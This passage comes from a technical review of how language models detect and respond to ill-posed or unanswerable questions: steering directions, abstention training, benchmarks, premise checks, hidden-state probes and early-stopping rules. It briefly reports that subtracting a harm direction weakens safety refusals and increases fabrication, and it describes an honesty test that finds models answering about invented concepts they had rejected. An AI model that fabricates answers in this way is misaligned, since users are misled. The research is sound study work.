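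So d can change what at least some models do, but both of these interventions made the answers worse. A developer would want to add d to an impossible question that the model has wrongly answered, to correct the response, but the main experiment did not test this. A coarser test on 16 models measured how much steering reduced made-up answers, but Du and Hu do not use it to make claims about individual models.

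### Directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

Itai and colleagues tested repairs using their separate directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. They derived each direction from 64 pairs of requests that shared a template and differed only in the part that should make the model decline.

When researchers asked Qwen3-4B "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", the model answered 1940. After they added the ambiguity direction in a middle layer, it asked which bill they meant. The same kind of intervention also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. When they subtracted the harm direction as the model answered a question about an invented film character, it named an actress who doesn't exist. A developer who weakens safety refusals may therefore also get more fabricated answers.

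The most effective directions for the three causes had pairwise cosines of 0.09 to 0.19, or angles of 79 to 85 degrees. Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions are partly shared, while Du and Hu call directions with a cosine of 0.087 nearly orthogonal. These descriptions are largely compatible. Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the overlap is real but small. A strong push along one direction can still move the model noticeably along another. However, Itai and colleagues studied only two small models, and the hidden states did not clearly separate ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones.

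*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traces how a model can recognise a flawed question and still answer it. Components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and components that favour abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the result. The balance between them before the first word matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases. Late layers can also make a model abstain when it should answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), offering "Unknown" as an option made models choose it for questions they could answer, even though their middle layers still carried the correct answer. Strengthening the late abstention signal for all questions would therefore replace some false passes with false blocks.

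### What training rewards

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because common tests reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that a guess is correct, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. In Chow's rule, an error and a reject then cost the same, so t = 1 and the best policy never rejects. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, guessing pays only when

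p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be correct.

This explains why models guess on hard questions better than it explains why they answer ill-posed ones. Marie Curie won only two Nobel Prizes, so a correct marking key would give no points for any year offered for her third. The connection is probably indirect. When nearly every question in training has an answer, objecting to a question almost never earns a reward, and the model likely carries the habit of answering over to questions that have no answer.

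Another explanation is that training for helpfulness teaches models to avoid unwelcome replies, which fits the 12 percent of GPT-4 responses that sounded useful but ignored the flaw. But helpfulness training did not create the separation that Du and Hu found. They compared six pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The impossibility signal already existed before tuning, at nearly right angles to the safety direction, and tuning raised the cosine between the two by only 0.037 on average. Instruction tuning seems to have left recognition and refusal unconnected, but the comparison doesn't measure whether it also made the models more inclined to answer.

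Training models to reason at length before answering may make them more inclined to answer flawed questions. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists the test's six reasons for abstaining: missing context, unknown answers, false premises, subjective questions, unclear intent and outdated information. Kirichenko and colleagues reported that reasoning training made abstention 24 percent worse on average.

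*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) documents this behaviour in models' written reasoning. One problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but doesn't state the initial rate. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the cost of the first 16 can't be determined. Models often wrote that the rate was missing, then assumed one and gave an exact price. Across 404 unanswerable questions, Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its reasoning nearly four times in five, and gave an unsupported answer in 42.7 percent of those cases. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward improved abstention.

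### Search can make abstention worse

Access to a search engine can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions, even though search might help them discover that a premise is false. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

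One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. Its rate of correct abstention dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent, while the average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7 to 50.2 percent. The typical harm was therefore modest, but looking things up did little or nothing to improve abstention.

Models may answer flawed questions because of the documents they retrieve. People write far more often about prizes that scientists won than about prizes they didn't win, and only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six models correctly abstained less than 20 percent of the time when all the retrieved documents appeared to support an answer, and about 90 percent of the time or more when all of them indicated that there was none. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that models denied the premise of unanswerable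 questions in 32.4 percent of responses without retrieval and 13.8 percent after a single retrieval.

### How large is the gap in newer models?

The models that Ahn and colleagues tested are old, so their results cannot show how large the gap is today. Anthropic ran a more current test for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It first asked models directly whether an invented concept or theory exists, then asked a question that assumed it does, such as how people typically apply it. A model failed if it rejected the concept when asked directly but answered the second question as if the concept were real.

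Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview was its most consistent model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports the card's chart as showing 80.0 percent for Mythos Preview, 76.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The chart labels these figures "dishonesty rate", which would make Mythos Preview the worst of the three. If the label is a mistake, as Anthropic's description implies, the best model still failed on about one question in five. Anthropic had made the test harder because earlier models had nearly reached the top score on the previous version, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

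Models from different companies vary widely in how often they reject flawed questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a benchmark of 100 nonsensical questions that use real professional terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 percent of them, Qwen 3.5 78 percent, GPT-5.4 48 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37 percent. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* added a chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions and partly challenged another 39. Turning on extended reasoning made the results worse for several model families.

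These scores measure how often models objected to flawed questions, not how often they recognised the flaws, because nobody asked the models separately whether each question made sense. The benchmark also contains no sound questions, so a model loses no points for objecting too readily, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges. Still, the results show that a low rate of objection is not inevitable.

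Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. That test concerns the limits of a model's knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about flawed questions.

### Train the model or add a separate gate?

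If recognition is already present, a developer can train the model to act on it. Li and Gu did this with a single example, the payphone problem. Their "teacher" was a copy of the model with an added instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The "student" received only the question. At each token of the student's output, training reduced the difference between the two models' predictions:

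loss = average over tokens of KL(student ‖ teacher)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The method needs no correct answers or labels because the teacher supplies the target. After ten training steps, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0 percent. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6 to 87.1 percent, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2 percent of them, up from none. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored produced no gain.

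Training changed how the model used information about answerability much more than it changed the information itself. A probe fitted to the original model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions almost equally well before and after training, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955, while the rate at which the model overrode its own diagnosis fell from 42.7 to 4.5 percent.

Much of this gain is available without training, since the instruction alone raised correct abstention to 74.8 percent. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction worked better than the one-example training. The test questions all had something missing, so the results don't show that the method would help with the question about Curie's third prize. Li and Gu tested only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that longer training makes models abstain on hard science questions that have answers.

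Ahn and colleagues made the decision a separate step within their model, DeIllusionLLM, which writes a marker for either diagnosing or answering before it continues. A version of Qwen2.5-72B trained on its own diagnoses and answers pointed out 67.8 percent of flaws under a plain request, up from 10.8 percent. However, a decision step inside the model can cause false blocks, as an external gate can. Another version, trained on GPT-4's outputs, responded with a diagnosis to about 13 percent of 187 sound questions about causation, though to none of 448 hard science questions.

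The alternative is to decide whether to answer in a separate step. Xie and colleagues had six models assess whether a question was answerable before answering it. Correct abstention rose from 50.2 to 61.5 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4 to 69.9 percent. A separate step lets developers measure its errors and change its threshold without retraining the model, but it takes more computation. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines a gate with an instruction to abstain, a design that needs 22 model calls per question in a typical setting. The instruction also caused GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain on 10 percent of answerable questions.

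Training is an attractive remedy for questions with missing conditions or formal impossibilities, because models often have the information needed to detect these flaws but fail to use it. The case for a separate gate is stronger for false presuppositions. If a model has wrongly learned that Curie won three Nobel Prizes, training it to reject questions it detects as flawed will not stop it from giving a date for the third prize, but a gate that checks a list of laureates can.

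## How can an ill-posed question be detected before an answer is written?

A list of laureates is enough to catch the question about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, but it doesn't help with questions about train fares or chiropractors. Methods that catch a wider range of ill-posed questions generally need more access to a language model. Some methods use only the words of the question, others have to call a model, and probes need the model's hidden states, which companies that sell model access rarely expose.

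### Fixed rules and required fields

When a system handles one narrow kind of request, its developer can write down what each request must contain. Let R be the set of required fields and F(x) the fields that the question and its context supply. The gate is then

pre(x) = 1 if R ⊆ F(x), and 0 otherwise

A train-booking service might require an origin, a destination and a date. "A train to Edinburgh on Friday" lacks an origin, so the gate stops the request and the system can ask for the missing detail. Rules can also catch contradictions, such as an arrival time earlier than the departure time, and some formal impossibilities. Du and Hu's example, cot(−540°), is easy to detect because the cotangent is undefined at every multiple of 180 degrees. These checks take very little computation, and a developer can see exactly why each question failed.

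Choosing the fields is the hard part. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) applied a rule of this kind to conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time. It counted a conversation as underspecified until the user had given every detail in a "sufficiency set" fixed in advance. Eight team members checked the 504 conversations and found that some sets also included details that merely confirmed a default. The team removed those details and dropped 81 conversations. A gate with the same fault would block requests that most people would answer without hesitation.

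Checking for required fields does not test whether their values are true. The third-prize question includes a person, a prize and an ordinal number, so it would pass. The method also depends on extracting the fields correctly, which is simple for a web form but often requires a language model when people write freely.

### A classifier trained on the question's text

A trained classifier can handle free text without a list of fields. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2025) presents HalluciBot, which estimates from the question's text whether a language model is likely to answer wrongly. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model small enough to run with little compute, so the gate doesn't need to run a large model.

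Most of the effort goes into creating the training labels. GPT-3.5 rewrote each of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets in five ways with the same meaning, then answered the original and the five rewrites, which gave about 2.2 million answers. If at least one of the six answers differed from the correct answer, the question was labeled "yes", meaning it risks a wrong answer. RoBERTa learned to predict this label from the original question and a tag for the task type, such as multiple choice.

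On test questions, HalluciBot was right 69.5 percent of the time. It flagged 82.6 percent of the risky questions, and 70.3 percent of the questions it flagged were risky. These figures overstate its usefulness because 59 percent of the test questions were risky, so a gate that flagged everything would have a precision of 59 percent. The published rates also imply that HalluciBot flagged about half of the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly all six times. This makes it poorly suited to blocking questions, though it could reasonably be used to select questions for a slower check.

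The larger problem is that the label measures difficulty for one model. A request to factor a 300-digit number is well-posed, but it would likely be labeled "yes" because GPT-3.5 will fail. Many of the flagged questions may be easy for a newer model, so the labels go out of date. Because Watson and colleagues compare each answer with a known correct one, their scheme also has no obvious way to label a question that has no correct answer.

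Any classifier that uses only the text also has trouble when one word determines whether a question is well-posed. It could learn that "third Nobel Prize" is suspicious, since no individual has won three. But the International Committee of the Red Cross has won three, so the phrase is sound in a question about that organisation.

### Asking a model to check the premises

A language model has learned many such facts, so a developer can ask it whether a question rests on a false premise. The simplest version adds an instruction to the prompt. A more elaborate version works in three steps:

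1. The model lists what the question presupposes, such as "Marie Curie won a third Nobel Prize".
2. The same model or a separate fact checker judges each presupposition, often with the help of retrieved documents.
3. If one is false, the system corrects it. Otherwise the model answers.

Checking a question's presuppositions before answering needs only ordinary access to a model, but it adds at least one call, and often one for each presupposition. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods of this kind on four sets of questions. In nearly all cases, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also wrongly "corrected" more sound questions.

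To find the weak step, the researchers gave models the correct list of presuppositions, so only fact checking could go wrong. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Syn-QA² contains questions generated from a database of facts, and Cancer-Myth contains questions about cancer.

| Question set | Evidence | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
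| Syn-QA² | None | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Syn-QA² | Web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Cancer-Myth | None | 93.0% | 32.8% |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search | 96.0% | 31.0% |

The checker tended to reject whatever it could not confirm, and web search barely helped. Letting the model reason before it judged made the cancer results worse. When it reasoned without documents, it accepted only 21.6 percent of the true presuppositions in that set.

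These errors compound when a question has several presuppositions. If the checker accepts each true presupposition 76.3 percent of the time, independently of the others, a question with three true presuppositions passes only 44 percent of the time.

False alarms also add up because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and judged that about 13 had a false presupposition. The sample is small, but if the share is right and each question has one presupposition, a gate with the web-search rates on Syn-QA² would catch about 122 of the 130 flawed questions in every 1,000 and wrongly stop about 206 of the 870 sound ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the 13 percent estimate, answering directly without a premise check scored best. But that ranking gives an unnecessary correction the same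 weight as a missed false premise. In medicine, where a false belief can lead someone to stop a treatment, a developer may prefer the extra corrections.

Premise checks may also overlook a false statement that is useful for the calculation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) adds one unsupported premise to school mathematics problems. Some of these premises supply a number the model can use, such as the price at which Wendi sells each item. Others are useless for the calculation, such as the claim that Wendi was born in Ohio. The paper finds that models check whether they have enough information rather than whether the information is supported, so they accept a false premise that supplies a needed number but would catch the problem if the number were missing. Using a price that the asker supplies is often reasonable, and the main tests did not tell models to reject such premises.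 Accepting the price is more dangerous when it comes from a retrieved document or another AI agent, because the user never vouched for it.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe scores a question by taking a weighted sum of the values in the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't rely on the model's written assessment of the question. The model computes hidden states anyway when it processes the prompt, so the extra computation is negligible. Wagner ran all his experiments on a laptop, where scoring 1,000 questions took 15 to 30 minutes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Because a probe needs access to the hidden states, a developer can build one for an open model but usually not for a model available only through a company's servers.

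Wagner compared this approach with those that need less computation on the same CREPE questions. He sampled 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions, all from one Reddit forum, and tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on answer confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its own answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
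| Classifier trained on the question's words | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The method in the last row scores questions along a difference of averages, as Du and Hu did with impossible questions. It beat the trained probe on every model, perhaps because a classifier with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples also learns chance patterns in the sample.

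Even the best of these scores is modest. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe rates a randomly chosen sound question as more suspect than a randomly chosen flawed one a quarter of the time. The same kind of probe reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, where the labels can largely be predicted from wording alone. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so part of what they learned carried over to false presuppositions, but most of their apparent accuracy did not.

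Newer models show the same limit on transfer. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems that lack a quantity, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on the dataset they were trained on. They also transferred between two datasets of the same kind, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages. But a probe trained on SelfAware's unknowable questions scored 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets, which is close to guessing.

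Probes trained on single questions failed in conversations too. In 74 to 98 percent of conversations, they signaled too early that the user had given enough information, typically by one or two turns. Probes trained on conversations scored 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages scored 0.91, so the hidden states added little.

A gate's threshold can fail to transfer to new datasets even when its ranking of questions does. Kamiński and colleagues found that, for two models, a gate calibrated on other datasets stopped 94 to 99 percent of the mathematics problems, half of which had answers, and none of the questions about passages. Across four models, the gate led to the right outcome (a correct answer or a justified abstention) in 52 to 61 percent of cases. A one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate did better, at 58 to 66 percent.

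This is consistent with Wagner's result. Most of the unanswerable questions in that comparison lacked something a model can notice by reading carefully, and the previous section showed that models often report such gaps when asked. On CREPE, asking the model worked poorly, and its hidden states gave a better signal. A developer who mainly expects incomplete questions should therefore try an instruction before building a probe.

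### Using a probe to decide when to challenge

Wagner also tested whether a moderately accurate probe is useful. The experiment used 240 CREPE questions that were not in the probe's training data, half of which had false presuppositions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a short answer. The challenge prompt added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

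Under the standard prompt, the model never explicitly disputed a premise. Under the challenge prompt, it disputed 74 percent of the false premises but also 57 percent of the sound ones, so the prompt produced more objections without making the model much better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones. In one case, it wrongly denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic.

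Wagner then used the probe to select the prompt for each question. The 35 percent of questions whose hidden states the probe rated most suspicious got the challenge prompt, and the rest got the standard one. For comparison, a random gate assigned the challenge prompt to the same share of questions.

| Policy | False premises disputed, Llama-3.1-8B | Sound questions disputed, Llama-3.1-8B | False premises disputed, Qwen2.5-7B | Sound questions disputed, Qwen2.5-7B |
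|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always challenge | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random gate | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Probe gate | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe gate clearly outperforms the random one. With Llama, it disputes more of the false premises and fewer of the sound questions while using the challenge prompt equally often. But it misses more than half of the false premises, whereas always using the challenge prompt misses about a quarter.

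These rates don't support Wagner's claim that the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges. In the balanced test, 56 percent of Llama's objections under the challenge prompt were to false premises, and the probe raised this to 75 percent. Real traffic has fewer flawed questions. If a quarter of the questions have false presuppositions, as on CREPE's forum, the figures fall to 30 percent without the probe and 50 percent with it, so half of the objections would still be mistaken even with the probe. At the 13 percent that Wang and colleagues estimated for chatbot users, about two in three would be mistaken.

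A model can also object to a false premise but give the wrong correction. Wagner compared the model's objections with CREPE's reference corrections using an automatic check of whether one text supports another. Of Llama's explicit objections to false premises, 53 percent passed. Some of the rest may have been correct, since the check can miss a paraphrase, but others replaced one error with another. The probe helps decide when to object, but it doesn't supply the facts for the correction.

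### The shape of a question's hidden states

An ordinary probe uses the hidden state at one token, whereas TIPS, the method of Jiang and colleagues, measures how the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens are arranged. It takes each token's hidden state at one chosen layer and reduces the number of dimensions, so that each token becomes a point and the question becomes a cloud of points. Two questions with the same number of tokens can have clouds of different shapes, such as one tight cluster or two separate ones.

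To describe the shape, the method links every pair of points no more than a distance ε apart. At ε = 0, no points are linked. As ε grows, nearby points join into groups, and the groups merge until only one is left. Links can also form a loop around a gap, which fills in as more distant points become linked. Persistent homology is the study of these features. The lifetime of a group or loop is the range of ε over which it exists, and features with long lifetimes describe the overall shape better than those with short ones.

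For example, suppose four points are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The points stay separate until ε reaches 1, when all four sides appear at once. Three merges reduce the four groups to one, so three groups each have a lifetime of 1. The sides also form a loop, which lasts until the diagonals appear and fill it in at ε = √2, about 1.41, so its lifetime is about 0.41.

TIPS reduces these lifetimes to seven numbers. Three describe the merging groups:

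- their average lifetime (1 for the square);
- how evenly the total is spread over them, measured with entropy (1, the maximum);
- the share of the total that belongs to the five longest lifetimes (1, since there are only three).

The other four describe the loops:

- their total lifetime divided by the cloud's diameter (0.29);
- the longest lifetime divided by the diameter (also 0.29);
- how evenly the total is spread over the loops (0, because there is only one);
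- whether there is any loop at all (1 for yes).

A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, then predicts from these seven numbers whether the question is ill-posed.

The idea is that the tokens of a question with several readings may form separate groups or rings. Jiang and colleagues prove that two of the seven numbers separate well-posed from ill-posed questions if the ideal clouds of the two classes differ enough and the model's own clouds don't distort them too much. The theorem doesn't establish that real questions meet these conditions. When the researchers plotted questions by their seven numbers, the well-posed and ill-posed ones overlapped substantially.

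TIPS was tested on eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. AmbigQA is a set of questions, some of which have several plausible readings. CLAMBER has nine classes here, its eight kinds of flaw plus "none". The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The main competing method, AEN, is a probe that uses the seven neurons most useful for predicting ambiguity.

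| Method | AmbigQA, two classes | CLAMBER, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| TIPS | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| AEN | 75.5% | 36.6% |
| Asking the model, with examples | 54.1% | 35.8% |

TIPS's average gains over AEN are about three points, but they vary by model. On AmbigQA, AEN did better on three of the eight models, by more than five points on Ministral-3-14B. On CLAMBER, TIPS was the best method for only four of the eight, and prompting beat it by about seven points or more on both Gemma models. The stronger argument for TIPS is consistency, since its AmbigQA scores stay between 78.0 and 79.3 percent across the eight models, while AEN's range from 66.5 to 83.6 percent.

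The researchers limited AEN to seven neurons so that both methods would use seven numbers. An ordinary probe uses thousands, so the comparison doesn't show whether shape adds anything to what such a probe can detect. The best score in the table is 39 percent on nine classes, so none of the methods can reliably identify which flaw a system should ask the user about.

TIPS keeps only the distances between the points in the cloud, discarding the cloud's position and orientation. Changing "second" to "third" in the question about Curie probably leaves those distances much the same. Neither test collection focuses on false presuppositions, so the results don't show that TIPS would detect them. TIPS also takes more computation than an ordinary probe, because the number of distances grows with the square of the number of tokens, and it needs the same access to the model's internals.

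### Checking for missing evidence in a single pass

Some questions are well-posed but unanswerable from the evidence the system may use. If the only document is about Curie's 1903 prize, it can't support an answer about her second prize. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) detects such questions with a difference of averages, like the one in Wagner's test. Here one average comes from prompts with sufficient evidence and the other from prompts with insufficient evidence, and the system abstains if a new prompt scores below a threshold. The method doesn't change the model, and it computes the score before the model starts writing.

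On four human-labeled question sets, this direction correctly classified whether the evidence was sufficient in 82.5 percent of cases with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.3 percent for asking the same model whether the passage was sufficient. The advantage comes mostly from harder questions. On SQuAD 2.0, where the answer usually lies in a sentence or two, the methods tied at 85.6 percent. On a version of MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the direction reached 79.3 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for asking the model.

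When the researchers applied a direction from one dataset to another, its average accuracy fell only to 80.2 percent. They also trained two classifiers to make the same judgement, one by adding a small network and the other by changing the model's weights. These were more accurate on their own datasets, at 84.2 and 91.2 percent, but fell to about 68 and 69 percent on others, which was worse than simply asking the model. The additional training seems to have fitted them to patterns specific to one dataset.

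Luo and colleagues also wanted to improve the model's answers, so they added a small network that edits the hidden states in the model's middle layers. In the smaller models, these edits also disturbed the states that the evidence check has to score. Running the model twice, with the edits for the answer and without them for the score, would avoid this. They instead trained a second small network to reconstruct the unedited state from the edited one, so that one run, the "single pass" in the title, gives both the answer and the score with half the computation.

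Luo and colleagues tested the system on a task in which the model chooses the better explanation of two observations, or abstains if both observations have been replaced by unrelated text. The smallest of the three main models chose correctly in 37.5 percent of cases on its own and in 75.3 percent with the full system, the same as with two runs. The test may be too easy because, as they note, altering the text leaves traces that a direction can detect in early layers, before the model could plausibly have judged the evidence.

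For a new dataset, the researchers set the threshold at the median score, which works because exactly half of their test questions lacked evidence. In a service where only a tenth of questions lack evidence, a median threshold would still block half of all questions, and at least four in five of the blocked questions would have evidence.

This check tests whether the evidence contains an answer, but doesn't establish that the evidence is true. If a document falsely states that Curie won a third prize in 1921, the gate would probably let a question about that prize through, because the document contains everything needed to answer it.

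### Stopping during the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a system another chance to notice a flaw. In the payphone problem described earlier, models often wrote that the initial rate was missing and then assumed one. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count such phrases as the model writes and stop it if there are too many. The method needs the text of the reasoning but not the model's hidden states, so it can work with a commercial model as long as the company shows the reasoning in full.

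The researchers built the list of 102 phrases from reasoning about 400 pairs of school mathematics problems, one complete and one with information removed. They trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart and kept phrases that helped the classifiers and clearly expressed doubt, such as "impossible to determine". A developer can then set a threshold for a particular model using only its reasoning on sound problems, which is practical because nobody can collect examples of every way users might ask a flawed question.

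There are two stopping rules, and both check the text every 250 tokens. The renewal rule compares the number of phrases with the number that sound problems would lead one to expect. Let N be the number of phrases in the first t tokens, and let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the gaps between phrases in the reasoning on sound problems. The rule computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

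Suppose that phrases normally come 100 tokens apart on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so about 10 are expected in 1,000 tokens. For a false-stop rate of 5 percent over eight checks, the limit for Z is about 2.49. After 1,000 tokens, the system therefore stops the model if there are 18 phrases, which give a Z of about 2.5, but lets it continue if there are 17, which give a Z of 2.2.

The density rule divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens so far. The developer records the highest density at any check for each sound problem, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these values exceed it.

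The researchers set the thresholds on one collection of school mathematics problems and tested 12 models on four others.

| Test set | Renewal rule: sound problems stopped | Renewal rule: ill-posed problems stopped | Density rule: sound problems stopped | Density rule: ill-posed problems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 3.8% | 69.8% | 5.4% | 70.9% |
| UMWP | 2.9% | 46.8% | 5.5% | 48.7% |
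| MiP | 1.1% | 71.2% | 3.2% | 73.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.8% | 66.4% | 2.6% | 75.3% |

The rules also saved 38 to 70 percent of the tokens models would have written on the ill-posed problems. They did worst on UMWP because its problems are short, and models often finished reasoning before the first check.

Both rules worked better on unfamiliar problems than a probe did. With Qwen3-14B, a probe applied every 250 tokens caught about 95 percent of the ill-posed problems in MiP and MMLU but also stopped about 40 percent of the sound ones. The density rule caught 83 to 86 percent of the ill-posed problems and stopped about 6 percent of the sound ones. As in the tests by Kamiński and colleagues, the probe's threshold did not carry over to new data, whereas phrases such as "impossible to determine" mean much the same in any problem.

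Stopping rules act later than the other methods, after the system has used compute on some of the reasoning. They also depend on that reasoning containing expressions of doubt. A model that has wrongly learned that Curie won three Nobel Prizes has no basis for flagging anything as missing, so its reasoning about the third prize may contain none of the 102 phrases.

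## What should the system do with a question it rejects?

A bare refusal is often the least helpful response. If someone asks when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize and the system replies only that it cannot answer, the person goes on believing that she won three. The reply "She won only two, in 1903 and 1911" corrects the mistake, and a gate that checked the question against a list of laureates already has that information.

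Researchers who score abstention usually accept corrections and requests for clarification as well as refusals. The grading rubric in the search experiments by Xie and colleagues gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and accepts either a plain refusal or the reply that leopards don't have wings. For an unclear question, it accepts a request for clarification or an answer that covers several perspectives. A high abstention score on this rubric therefore doesn't show whether people received anything useful.

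| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the premise | The question takes something false for granted, and the system has a source for the truth | "Curie won only two Nobel Prizes" |
| Ask for a missing detail | The answer depends on something only the person can supply | "How long should the meeting be?" |
| Ask for access or evidence | The request is clear, but the system lacks a tool, permission or document | "I need permission to edit the spreadsheet" |
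| Answer under a stated assumption | One reading is much more likely than the rest, and a wrong guess is easy to fix | "Taking the positive square root, 3" |
| Abstain and give the reason | No reply from the person would make an answer possible | "No record survives of the birds over Paris that day" |

Developers have to build in the option to ask for clarification or abstain, because most models rarely do either unprompted. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, gave six models real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Without special instructions, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3 percent of the questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models typically answered more than 95 percent of questions, though Claude models asked for clarification more often than others.

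### Sorting requests by the smallest repair

Unlu proposes a formal way to choose the response. It judges a request u against the evidence e in the conversation, the available tools and permissions z, and the rules in force κ, such as "use only this excerpt". The expression solvable(u, e, z, κ) is true if the system can give a correct answer, or take an action that completes the request, without breaking the rules. The smallest repair that would make the request solvable then determines the response:

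- **Complete:** the request is solvable as it stands, so the system answers.
- **Clarifiable:** one clarification c from the user makes solvable(u ⊕ c, e, z, κ) true, so the system asks for it.
- **Support-blocked:** one tool, permission or document s makes solvable(u, e, z ⊕ s, κ) true, so the system requests it.
- **Unsupported now:** neither repair is enough, so the system abstains.

The symbol ⊕ means the system adds the new item to what it already has. Unlu illustrates the four states with a table of gross and net revenue for the first three quarters of a year.

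| Request | What blocks it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the net revenue for Q2?" | Nothing | Answer: $95,000 |
| "What is the revenue for Q2?" | Gross ($120,000) and net ($95,000) both fit | Ask which one the user means |
| "Update the Q2 net revenue cell in the spreadsheet to $98k" | The system cannot edit the spreadsheet | Request access |
| "What will our Q4 net revenue be?" | The table stops at Q3, and the rules forbid other sources and follow-up questions | Abstain |

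The right response depends on the rules as much as on the question's wording. If the rules allowed the user to supply a forecast, the question about Q4 would be support-blocked, and the system should ask for the forecast instead of abstaining.

The scheme handles some requests with more than one obstacle badly. Suppose a user asks the system to change the Q2 revenue to $98,000 without saying which column to edit, and the system has no access to the spreadsheet. The user could solve the problem with two short replies, but no single repair would be enough, so by definition the request is unsupported and the system should abstain. Unlu kept such cases out of the test by allowing each request only one main obstacle. A working system could ask for both the column and the spreadsheet.

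The scheme also has no action for correcting a false premise. No clarification or tool can supply the date of Curie's third Nobel Prize, because she won only two, so the question fits best with the unsupported requests. A system that follows the scheme literally would abstain when it could have corrected the mistake.

Not every ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question. If a user asks for the Q2 revenue, answering "$120,000 gross, or $95,000 net" gives the right figure on either reading and saves the user a reply, yet Unlu's labels would count it as an error. Asking is more clearly necessary when the system has to act on one reading, such as when a calendar invitation needs a single duration.

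### The test on 32 requests

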